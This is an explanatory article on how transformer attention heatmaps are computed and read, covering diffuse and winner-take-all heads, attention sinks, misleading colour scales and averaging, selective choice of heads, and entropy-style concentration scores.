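# Attention heatmaps as evidence: diffuse heads, winner-take-all heads, and claims about model architecture

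## Attention heads, heatmaps and the two patterns

An attention heatmap is a grid of coloured cells that shows how one attention head behaves. Attention heads are parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models and many image models. The colours show how strongly each position in a text or image draws on the other positions. Researchers use heatmaps to argue that a head singles out one word, or that it spreads its weight over a whole sentence. People who propose a new form of attention often print a heatmap from the standard design beside one from their own, as part of the case for the new design. Judging this evidence requires knowing how the cell values are calculated.

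### From tokens to attention weights

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Image models cut a picture into small patches and use those as tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only in the heads, so anyone who wants to know how one word affected another starts there. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

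Inside a head, learned matrices convert each token's vector into three shorter vectors. The head compares the query vector of one position with the key vectors of the positions available to it, and the comparison decides how much of each position's value vector, the information a token passes on, goes into the output. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the computation in one line:

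Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one position to a row, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives the dot product of every query with every key. After the division by √dₖ, the result for query position i and key position j is the logit sᵢⱼ, the raw match between the two. Softmax then turns each row of logits into attention weights:

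wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)]

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights in a row sum to one. The head's output at position i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to its input vectors.

The factor √dₖ directly affects how concentrated a row is. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger logits. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large logits would push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. Their heads had dₖ = 64, so they divided the dot products by 8.

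Suppose that in the four-token text "The dog barked loudly", the row whose query is "loudly" has logits of 4 for "barked", 2 for "dog", 1 for "loudly" itself and 0 for "The". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. Dividing each by that total gives the weights. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every logit halved.

| Key token | Logit | Weight | Halved logit | Weight |
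|---|---|---|---|---|
| barked | 4 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.58 |
| dog | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.21 |
| loudly | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| The | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |

With the original logits, the head's output is close to a copy of the value vector of "barked". Halving the logits keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the output a blend in which the other three tokens supply more than two fifths of the weight. The weights depend only on the gaps between logits. A gap of 2 makes one weight about 7.4 times as large as another, and a gap of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as large. Adding the same number to all four logits would not change the weights.

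Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot lower them all together when no token in the text is useful to it. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) gives this constraint as a reason for changing the formula. Some recent models loosen the constraint. DeepSeek-V4, for instance, has a built-in sink parameter that can take up part of the weight in a row, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than one. Even so, the first token of the text can still receive a substantial share, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026).

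### Drawing the grid

A heatmap shows the table of weights as colours. Each row is a query position and each column is a key position, so the example above would fill the bottom row of a four-by-four grid, with one strong cell under "barked". Papers plot the same kind of weights in different ways. Some plots run from black for zero to white for one, others use darker shades for larger weights, and some tools draw lines of varying thickness between two copies of the sentence.

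In most language models, the grid is a triangle. These models learn to predict the next token, so they must not have access to later tokens. Designers enforce this with a causal mask, which sets every logit for a later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the cells above the diagonal stay empty. The first token, "The", can draw only on itself, so the top row has a single cell of weight 1 in every head of every such model. The row for "dog" has two cells, and the row for "barked" has three. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, fills in missing words and has access to the text on both sides of them. It has no causal mask, so its heatmaps are full squares.

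### What the patterns look like

A row is winner-take-all when one token holds nearly all the weight, which appears on the grid as a single strong cell in an otherwise faint line. A head is winner-take-all when most of its rows are, and its strong cells often line up. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) showed that in layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small, each token puts most of its weight on the token just before it. On a grid, this would appear as a diagonal stripe one step off the main diagonal.

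A diffuse row spreads its weight over many tokens, with none dominant. Vig and Belinkov show a head in GPT-2's lowest layer that distributes its weight roughly evenly over all the previous tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found similar heads in BERT, mostly in the lower layers, which typically give no single word more than 10% of their weight. Such a head outputs something like an average of the whole sentence. An even row also looks fainter as it gets longer, because each cell has a weight of 0.25 with four tokens but only 0.001 with a thousand.

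Many rows are neither diffuse nor winner-take-all. In the row with weights of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, the first weight is clearly the largest but still well short of the total. People describing heatmaps easily mistake such rows for winner-take-all.

An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives much attention whatever its content. It appears on a heatmap as a vertical stripe because many rows put their weight in the same column. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) saw from thumbnails of GPT-2's heads that many put all their weight on the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, produced when the text does not contain whatever the head responds to. Vig and Belinkov then measured the effect over a large sample of Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token, and in some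 heads more than 97% did. They excluded this attention from their analysis because they considered it uninformative.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name four years later and tested whether the meaning of the first tokens mattered. Xiao and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in its memory. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. It fell to 5.40 when they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and was 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from keeping tokens at the start, whatever their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attribute the attention on the first tokens to the softmax, which has to put the weight somewhere, and to the causal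 mask, which makes the first token available to every later position.

Sinks occur beyond the first token and beyond language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists punctuation marks, the marker tokens in BERT's input, and patches of plain background in image models. It also defines a sink more strictly, as a token that receives exceptional weight and carries little information. A heatmap shows only the weight, so the reader has to determine by other means whether a bright column belongs to an uninformative token or to one that matters to the whole text.

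### Three claims that sound alike

"This head focuses on one token" can mean that a particular row is concentrated, that the head's rows are concentrated for most inputs, or that the head always gives the most weight to the same token. Writers conflate these claims, although each needs different evidence. A single heatmap is enough to check the first claim, but it provides little evidence for the second. The third can be false even when every row in the heatmap is concentrated on one token, because different rows may concentrate on different tokens.

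In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with one layer and one head on artificial text. Each character was drawn with fixed probabilities that depended on the character before it, except after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), where the text repeated the character just before the trigger. In the trained model's heatmap, the rows for triggers concentrate on the preceding character, which is the one to copy. The other rows concentrate on the start-of-text token. Every row is therefore concentrated, but the head retrieves information only in the trigger rows and appears to be inactive in the rest.

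Full-sized models do the same. One head in BERT's eighth layer links direct objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues found that the word with the largest weight was the correct verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always guesses a fixed distance. For words that are not nouns, the same head puts most of its weight on the separator token that marks the end of a stretch of text. GPT-2's previous-token head instead picks the same relative position every time, so the token it picks changes with every row.

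A head's behavior can also depend on the kind of text. Guo and colleagues examined a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B on Wikipedia prose and on computer code from GitHub. The head is a sink on the prose, where its weight falls on the first token, but not on the code. Someone who had seen only the Wikipedia heatmaps could have described them correctly but would have wrongly concluded that the head is a sink on all text.

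A sink head has a winner-take-all pattern but may select nothing relevant. Its contribution to the model's output also depends on the value vectors, since a large weight on a very small value vector adds little. However, some heads that attend heavily to the first token still add information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) traces a group of early GPT-2 heads that do this by writing the current position into their output.

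### From alignment plots to paired heatmaps

Attention heatmaps are older than the transformer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added an attention mechanism to a recurrent network, an earlier design that processes words one after another, and trained it to translate English into French. They printed four grids, with the English words along one side, the French along the other, and lighter cells for larger weights. They chose one sentence arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no words unknown to the model. Most of the weight ran down the diagonal, but it left the diagonal where the word order differed, as it should. For "European Economic Area", the model produced the French words in reverse order, and the bright cells followed that order.

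Those grids also include an example where spreading the weight helped. The English "the" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the noun. In translating "the man", the model put weight on both words and correctly produced "l'". With all its weight on "the", it would have lacked information about the noun. The evidence that the design translated better came from BLEU scores, not the grids. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the model scored 26.75, compared with 17.82 for the same kind of network without attention.

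Within a year, researchers were using the plots to compare designs. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) compared "global" attention, which covers the whole source sentence, with "local" attention, which covers a small window, and described the local map as much sharper. This was almost inevitable, since the window forces most weights to zero. The paper also noted that nobody had yet assessed such alignments as a whole, and did so on 508 sentence pairs with human-made alignments. Local attention made fewer alignment errors than global attention, but the variant with the lowest error rate (0.34) scored 18.6 BLEU on translation, below the 19.0 of a rival with an error rate of 0.36. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) doubted that attention works as a word alignment at all.

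Transformers gave researchers many more attention maps to show, because each head in each layer has its own. Vaswani and colleagues printed a few in an appendix, including maps of two heads that appeared to connect "its" to the noun it stands for, and suggested that the design might also make models more interpretable. Later papers on new kinds of attention also print maps. *Softmax-free Linear Transformers* (2022) shows the maps of four designs for one patch of an image. *Softpick* (2025), which replaces the softmax with a function whose outputs need not sum to one, shows maps from both versions for the same three sample texts. The opening figure of *Differential Transformer* (2024) shows a standard model giving little weight to an answer placed among many documents and the new model giving it much more, with a retrieval score alongside. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025),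 by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, shows a bright first column in the ordinary model and almost none in the gated one.

The two pairs of heatmaps present different changes as improvements. The Differential Transformer's figure shows more weight on one relevant span, while the gated model's shows less weight on one irrelevant token. Each pair establishes that two models distributed their weight differently on the inputs shown. Readers are usually also invited to conclude that the difference is typical of the two designs, changes what the heads pass on, and explains why the new model scores better.

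## What the eye can and cannot learn from a heatmap

A heatmap can mislead even when every weight in it is correct. Someone chooses which head to plot and on which text, plotting software turns the weights into colours, and readers judge the weights from those colours. Any of these steps can make a diffuse head look winner-take-all, or the reverse.

### From weights to colours

To colour a cell, the software converts its weight to a number from 0 to 1 and looks up the matching colour. *Colormap Normalization*, a page in the manual for the widely used plotting library Matplotlib, describes the default conversion as linear between a lower and an upper limit. Unless the user sets these limits, Matplotlib uses the smallest and largest values in the data. The strongest colour can therefore mean a weight of 0.9 in one grid and 0.05 in the next. Readers can compare two grids by eye only if both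 use the same limits.

In this example, two rows each cover 100 tokens. Row A is winner-take-all, with a weight of 0.901 on one token and 0.001 on each of the other 99. Row B is diffuse, with a weight of 0.109 on one token and 0.009 on each of the other 99, which together hold 89% of the weight. The table gives each cell's position on the colour scale, from 0 for the weakest colour to 1 for the strongest.

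| Colour scale | A: top cell | A: other cells | B: top cell | B: other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear, each row divided by its largest weight | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Linear, clipped at 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, 0.0001 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, row A has one strong cell and row B looks almost blank. Dividing each row by its largest weight makes row B look winner-take-all too, because each row then has one cell at full strength and the rest are faint. Clipping the scale at 0.1 has the same effect, because the largest weights in row A (0.901) and row B (0.109) both get the strongest colour. A logarithmic scale, which Matplotlib offers for values of very different sizes, makes faint structure visible, but it also raises row A's other cells to a quarter of the scale, although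 together they hold only a tenth of the weight.

Some plots rescale each head instead of each row. In an ordinary causal language model this changes nothing if the grid includes the top row, where the first token has a weight of 1 in every head. If the author crops that row, or plots a model without a causal mask, the top of the colour scale drops to the largest weight shown, and a diffuse head appears in strong colours.

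Tool designers sometimes choose such settings on purpose. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for inspecting a model that answers questions about images. Its overview shows each of 136 attention maps as a rectangle, coloured by the share of tokens a row needs to reach 90% of its weight. The boundaries between colours roughly double, from 12 to 25 to 50%, so that the most concentrated maps stand out. Users can summarize a map's rows by their minimum, median or maximum. If fewer than half of the rows are concentrated, the map looks diffuse under the median, but even one such row makes it look concentrated under the minimum.

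Heatmaps of long texts can also lose detail when they are shrunk to fit a page. A text of 4,096 tokens has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, but a printed figure may have room for only 512 by 512 pixels, so each pixel stands for an 8 by 8 block of weights. Suppose that every token puts all its weight on the token just before it. If the software averages each block, the diagonal stripe fades to about 0.11, because only 7 of the 64 weights in each diagonal block are 1. If it takes the largest weight in each block, the stripe keeps its full strength but becomes two pixels wide, because the first query in each group of eight attends to the last key of the group before. Two pixels cover 16 tokens, so the reader can no longer tell which token the head attends to. If the software keeps only every eighth row and column, starting with the first, the stripe vanishes, because no remaining query comes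 right after a remaining key. A sink on the first token would still appear at full strength, so the heatmaps could show sinks but no previous-token heads, even if the model has both.

Jaunet and colleagues acknowledged that heatmaps run out of space as inputs grow, but used them because their model received at most 36 image objects and a short question.

### What averaging removes

Authors often average many rows, heads or texts into one heatmap to make it more representative, but averaging can make winner-take-all rows look diffuse. Suppose that ten queries share ten keys, and each query puts all its weight on a different key. Each key receives a weight of 1 from one query and 0 from the other nine, so its average is 0.1. The average row therefore has ten cells of 0.1, exactly as it would if all ten queries had spread their weight evenly.

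A concentrated average is good evidence that the individual rows are concentrated. If an average row gives one token a weight of 0.9, then at least four fifths of the individual rows must give that token more than half of their weight, since no weight can exceed 1. A diffuse average is much weaker evidence, because it can come from diffuse rows, concentrated rows or a mixture of the two.

Averaging heatmaps over many texts combines weights by position, so it best preserves the patterns of heads that attend by position. First-token sinks and previous-token stripes survive because they occupy the same cells in every text. The BERT head that links objects to their verbs loses its pattern because the verb's position varies between sentences. When a head behaves differently on different kinds of text, the average may describe none of them. For example, the Llama 2 head that is a sink on prose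 but not on code would show a moderately bright first column in an average over equal amounts of both.

Averaging over heads can create a pattern that no head has. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token and another puts all its weight on the first token, a heatmap of their average shows two stripes of 0.5. A reader would reasonably conclude that each query splits its weight between two tokens, although in each head all of the weight goes to one token.

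### How well people read colours

Even with a single head, fixed limits and no averaging, the reader has to judge the weights from the colours, which people do poorly. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people to type the value represented by each of a series of single marks. Some marks varied in lightness or saturation, and others in length, tilt or position along a line. Lightness produced the largest errors of the nine conditions.

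The published scores include one eighth added to every error, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Without that addition, the typical error is about 21 percentage points for lightness, 15 for saturation and 9 for position. With an error of 21 points, a reader could see a weight of 0.6 as about 0.4 or 0.8, and the higher reading could make a mixed row look close to winner-take-all. The participants worked on their own screens and saw the full range of shades only before each block of trials, so readers with a colour key beside the grid may do somewhat better.

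A colour key solves only part of the problem. Han and Nacenta point out in *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations on Human Performance and Preference* that people find it difficult to match a colour to a key and to remember a colour. Simultaneous contrast also makes the same grey look darker on a light background than on a dark one. On a plot with darker shades for larger weights, a cell of 0.3 will therefore tend to look stronger in an otherwise empty row than beside a cell of 0.7.

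In three experiments with 25 people in 2020, Han and Nacenta tested heatmaps with digits on top of the colours. Accuracy was 10 to 60 percentage points higher than with a plain heatmap, depending on the task. People took longer to find the highest or lowest value and to outline clusters, but not to locate a given value. The digits were legible because the experiments used an 84-inch display. In a paper, digits fit on a heatmap of a ten-token sentence but not on a grid of a thousand tokens.

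Colour also affects how people read a heatmap. In *Effect of color palettes in heatmaps perception* (Molina, Middel and Vázquez, 2023), 85 people read values from grids of 30 by 30 cells. They tended to underestimate values shown in shades of blue and overestimate those shown in Viridis, a popular palette that runs from purple through green to yellow. The same attention weights could therefore seem stronger or weaker to readers depending on the palette a paper uses.

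Researchers disagree about which end of the scale is easiest to read. Lee and colleagues also had people compare pairs of patches and found that small differences in lightness were easiest to detect near white. This would favour plotting small weights in pale colours, which would make a diffuse background easier to notice. Molina and colleagues, however, thought the almost white blues in their grids were difficult to distinguish. The tasks differed, as Lee's participants compared two patches side by side and Molina's searched 900 small cells for a value.

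Attention maps also contain fine detail, where the choice of palette matters most. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a paper on colour scales, calculated how visible differences in the data become under various palettes. The palettes performed similarly on smooth data and diverged on data that varied finely, in line with earlier experiments on people. A sink or a previous-token stripe is one cell wide, the finest detail the data can contain.

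Colour is much better at showing where values are high or low, and the overall structure they form, than at conveying exact values. A reader can usually trust the impression that a grid has a bright first column or a diagonal stripe, but should be wary of judging by eye that the stripe holds 70% of the weight rather than 50%.

Someone can also see a pattern correctly without knowing what the model will do. Jaunet and colleagues hid their model's answers from six experts in neural networks and asked each to predict the answers to six questions using VisQA. The experts correctly predicted whether the model would be right about 75% of the time, and its specific answer 61% of the time. That is better than guessing, since the questions were balanced between successes and failures, but the results rest on only 36 judgments of each kind. The experts could also use the rest of the tool, so their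 accuracy can't be credited to the heatmaps alone.

A larger experiment on a different kind of picture gave a similarly modest result. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) studied units in an older type of image network that does not use attention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the one they thought would activate a given unit more strongly. They were right 60% of the time without help, and 66 to 68% of the time when they could also see pictures that strongly activate the unit. Synthetic images designed to isolate the cause of the activation helped no more than ordinary photographs. No comparable figure exists for attention heatmaps alone, but the experiment suggests that a clear picture may not help people much in predicting how a network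 will respond.

### Choosing the head and the example

A small language model has 144 heads, and each produces a new grid for every text, so authors can print only a tiny fraction of these grids. How they choose which grids to print determines what claims the printed grids can support.

In *When Geometry Aligns*, Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) studied the effect of mirroring the vectors inside an image model from left to right. Their attention maps came from ViT-B/16, an image transformer that also has 12 layers of 12 heads, and always showed head 0 of the chosen layer. They explain in an appendix that they chose head 0 because, on preliminary inspection, it had compact patterns, strong weights on the foreground object, little spread over the background and a clear match with regions that people recognize.

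These are sensible reasons for choosing an illustration, but they limit what it can show. The authors picked the head because it was compact and focused on objects, so its heatmaps cannot be evidence that heads in image transformers generally are. The number 0 has no special meaning, since the heads of a layer start training from random values and their order is arbitrary. Jaunet and colleagues had to search all the heads in a layer to find the counterpart of one head in another version of their model. Plotting head 0 without looking first would have been much like drawing a head at random, but plotting it because it looked clear makes it a selected example.

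After mirroring the vectors, Faramarzi and colleagues found that head 0 still attended to the same parts of the object, now at the mirrored location. This would happen with any head, because rearranging a head's queries, keys and values in the same way also rearranges its attention weights, as a short proof in the paper's appendix shows. For this claim, choosing head 0 only makes the effect easier to see, because its pattern is compact and a shift in a diffuse pattern would be nearly invisible.

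Another result does depend on the head. The authors fed the model simple test images and their mirror images and compared the attention maps. The similarity score was a perfect 1.00 for round blobs but only 0.52 to 0.58 for stripes and 0.62 to 0.65 for diagonal gradients. They concluded that the attention they selected responds differently to images with a direction. Other heads might have scored higher or lower, and the paper suitably limits its claim to "this selected attention field". The result does not establish a fact about image transformers in general. The authors chose which generated images to print more safely, by drawing them uniformly at random from 105,000.

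Searching many heads also makes rare patterns easy to find. Suppose a striking pattern appears in any given head with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Someone who looks through 144 heads then has a 76% chance of finding at least one head with the pattern. Its heatmap would prove that such a head exists, which is sometimes all an author needs. But it would give almost no information about how common such heads are, unless the author also reported how many heads they looked at.

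Choosing heatmaps at random helps, but a small sample can still miss many exceptions. If 20 randomly chosen heatmaps of a head all show the same pattern, the head could still depart from it on up to 14% of texts, at 95% confidence. This is one reason comparisons of model designs based on a single pair of heatmaps are weak.

### HeadVis: looking, then testing

Looking at heads is still a good way to discover what they do, provided that researchers then test their impressions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic and uses it to study four heads in the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Users can browse a head's attention over many texts, starting with those on which it is most active. They can also examine what produces a weight. A separate model breaks the vectors inside Haiku into features from a set of 10 million, each of which responds to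 something fairly specific, such as a rhyming sound or a mention of Zambia. The tool uses these features to split a logit into a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. Luger and colleagues call this attribution.

One induction head shows the method working well. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came next. Looking at the heatmap for a poem, Luger and colleagues noticed a head that did this for repeated words but also attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not occurred before. Attribution explained why. The largest term paired a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after a similar sound, so the head was matching rhymes. The usual numerical score for induction heads would have missed this because it counts only exact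 repetitions.

#### One head with three behaviors

Earlier research had identified a head that helps the model track the current line's length. At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break. When Luger and colleagues browsed its attention over ordinary text, they found two more behaviors, both unrelated to line width. The model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

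Luger and colleagues found all three behaviors by looking at which tokens attend to which. To check whether the behaviors were also distinct inside the head, they collected the token pairs with the largest effect on its output and plotted their query, key and output vectors in a few dimensions. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three plots. They treat such clusters only as a hint, because vectors can differ in ways that do not affect the attention weights. They are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated behaviors, since few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three. For future work, they propose a stricter test that would split the head into three, one for each behavior, and check whether together they reproduce the original output.

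Luger and colleagues kept the rest of a sentence fixed, varied the year, and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The heatmaps and the attributions on individual examples had both suggested that the behavior covered every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither revealed the cut-off, because both describe only the examples a researcher happens to examine. Only 13 of the 1,000 years were exceptions, so someone who tested 50 years at random would have had about an even chance of missing all of them.

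#### A head that resisted description

Earlier research had also found a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. None of the texts on which the head is most active were multiple-choice questions. The heatmaps gave only a vague idea of what it was doing on those texts, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers. Plots of its vectors showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

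Attribution suggested that the head has a broader role. In multiple-choice questions, texts the model had to classify as positive or negative, and dialogues between two speakers, the head attended from a position where the model was about to mention something to the place where that thing was stored. The features differed completely from one case to the next, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single, general behavior, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every example. An accurate heatmap of this head on a multiple-choice question would still give the wrong idea of what the head does.

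#### The odd place out

The most instructive head attends mainly between place names, along with some people and sports teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although Kidd is best known as a Nets player. This counted against the obvious guess that the head links teams to their players. Luger and colleagues explored further by writing their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

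The new guess was that the head avoids things that belong together and attends to the one that does not fit. To test it, they generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in a certain country, although one was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

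The head's vectors supported the same account. After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues compared the query vectors of countries with the key vectors of cities on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with its own cities and 0.01 with cities elsewhere. Before the head's matrices acted on them, the vectors for a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head itself reverses the sign of the similarity.

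This did not make the head's behavior on ordinary text easy to interpret. Some examples contained no places, and in others all the places were in the same region. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, and nothing in the heatmap could explain why.

In the attribution, the largest term paired a feature for Ivory Coast at the query with a feature for Zambia at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written features for Zambia into the vector at "a". The head with the bright column therefore seemed to be responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, although the token in that column was the article "a".

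If so, changing the country should remove the mismatch. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This fits the explanation, since most foreign countries drew more attention to "a" than Zambia did. But Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case. Most of the drop from 0.87 occurred even with another foreign country, so the mismatch can account for only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places.

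Inspection gave the first clue in each of these cases, and it was enough to find the three behaviors of the line-width head. Controlled inputs and analysis of the vectors revealed the limit at 1986, the rule about foreign cities and the reason for the attention to "a". All the analyses examined one query and one key at a time. Luger and colleagues note that their approach could not detect rules in which the weight on one key depends on which other keys are present, such as "attend to a name if there is one, otherwise to the first token". A single heatmap cannot reveal such a rule either, because it shows which key got the most weight in one text but not where the weight would go if that key were absent.

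### Is a head the right thing to look at?

The line-width head raises doubt about the practice of labelling heads. Heatmaps of a line break, a year and a long word would each have led to a different, incomplete label. A transformer's design doesn't require a head to have only one function. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write unrelated information in different directions, which later layers can distinguish.

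Some behaviors may also involve several heads at once. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such behaviors in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a second model, with 100,000 features, to reproduce the output of an attention layer. Each feature moved information between tokens using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. They then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens with no apparent connection.

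Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate support for what they call attention superposition, the idea that a model spreads some of its attention behaviors over several heads. Some of the difference could have come from training, though, since a model that must commit each feature to one head may be harder to train well. A further experiment suggested that behaviors may also span layers. At the same error, a single set of features for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate sets. The researchers asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

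More than a year later, Luger and colleagues write that they suspect some behaviors are spread across heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to find a behavior that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when someone views a few heads together. The 2025 experiments are indirect evidence that such behaviors exist.

If some behaviors are spread across several heads, a heatmap of one head would sometimes show only a fragment of a behavior, and averaging over all heads would not recover the rest. The features that Jermyn and colleagues found had different weights for different heads, some of them negative. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. An ordinary attention heatmap cannot show this pattern, because softmax never produces negative weights.

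## Measuring how concentrated a head is

Researchers can avoid misjudging a heatmap's colours by calculating a concentration score from the attention weights. A score also lets them cover every head of a model on thousands of texts, which nobody could do by eye. However, they use several such scores, and these can rank the same two rows of weights in opposite orders.

### Scores for a single row

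A row has n weights, w₁ to wₙ, that sum to one. The simplest concentration score is the largest weight. It directly matches the definition of winner-take-all, but it doesn't show how the rest of the weight is distributed.

Entropy uses all the weights. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens have the same weight. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. Both this exponential and the inverse of the sum of squared weights measure the effective number of tokens, ranging from 1 when one token has all the weight to n when all weights are equal.

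The 90% count is the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the weight, starting with the token that has the largest weight. Some papers report the share of weights below a chosen threshold and usually call it sparsity.

The table applies these scores to two rows. The long-tailed row has 100 tokens, one with a weight of 0.5 and 99 that share the other 0.5 equally. The even row has ten tokens with a weight of 0.1 each.

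| Score | Formula | Long-tailed row | Even row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | max wⱼ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Entropy, H | −Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ | 2.99 | 2.30 |
| Exponential of entropy | exp(H) | 19.9 | 10 |
| Inverse sum of squares | 1 / Σ wⱼ² | 4.0 | 10 |
| 90% count | smallest k whose k largest weights reach 0.9 | 81 | 9 |
| Share of weights below 0.01 | number below 0.01, divided by n | 99% | 0% |

Neither the long-tailed row nor the even row is winner-take-all. The long-tailed row looks more concentrated by its largest weight, inverse sum of squares and share of tiny weights, but the even row looks more concentrated by entropy and the 90% count.

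The scores differ because the small weights affect each one differently. Squaring shrinks a weight of 0.005 to 0.000025, so all 99 small weights add only 0.0025 to a sum of squares that would otherwise be 0.25. The same weights contribute 2.64 to the total entropy of 2.99. Reaching 90% of the total weight takes the large weight plus 80 of the small ones.

Even two papers that both report "entropy" can therefore rank rows differently by concentration. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses Rényi entropy of order 2, the logarithm of the inverse sum of squares. On this scale, the long-tailed row scores 1.38 and the even row 2.30, so the long-tailed row is more concentrated.

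The results also depend on the cut-off. The long-tailed row needs one token to reach 50% of its weight and the even row needs five, so a 50% count ranks the two rows in the opposite order from a 90% count. The long-tailed row's share of tiny weights falls from 99% to zero if the threshold drops from 0.01 to 0.005, because its small weights are just above 0.005.

Long rows also have many tiny weights whether or not they are concentrated. *ALISA* (2024), a paper on reducing the memory that language models need, found a sparsity of 80 to 95% in Meta's OPT models, and close to 99% in some layers. But in a perfectly even row of 1,000 tokens, every weight is 0.001, so a threshold of 0.01 would give a sparsity of 100%. *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling* (2025) measured sparsity more carefully, using three thresholds and row lengths from 100 to 1,000, but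 only for one head in each of two layers of Llama 2-7B.

### Adjusting for length

The highest possible entropy is 4.85 for a row of 128 tokens and 6.91 for a row of 1,000, so a head that always spreads its weight evenly over the whole text scores higher on longer texts, even though its behavior is the same. The same problem affects comparisons between model designs. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) plots raw entropy for models that attend over the whole prompt and for models that attend over only one region of it, and notes that the two have different maximums. It uses the plots to generate hypotheses, and warns that low entropy does not imply better performance.

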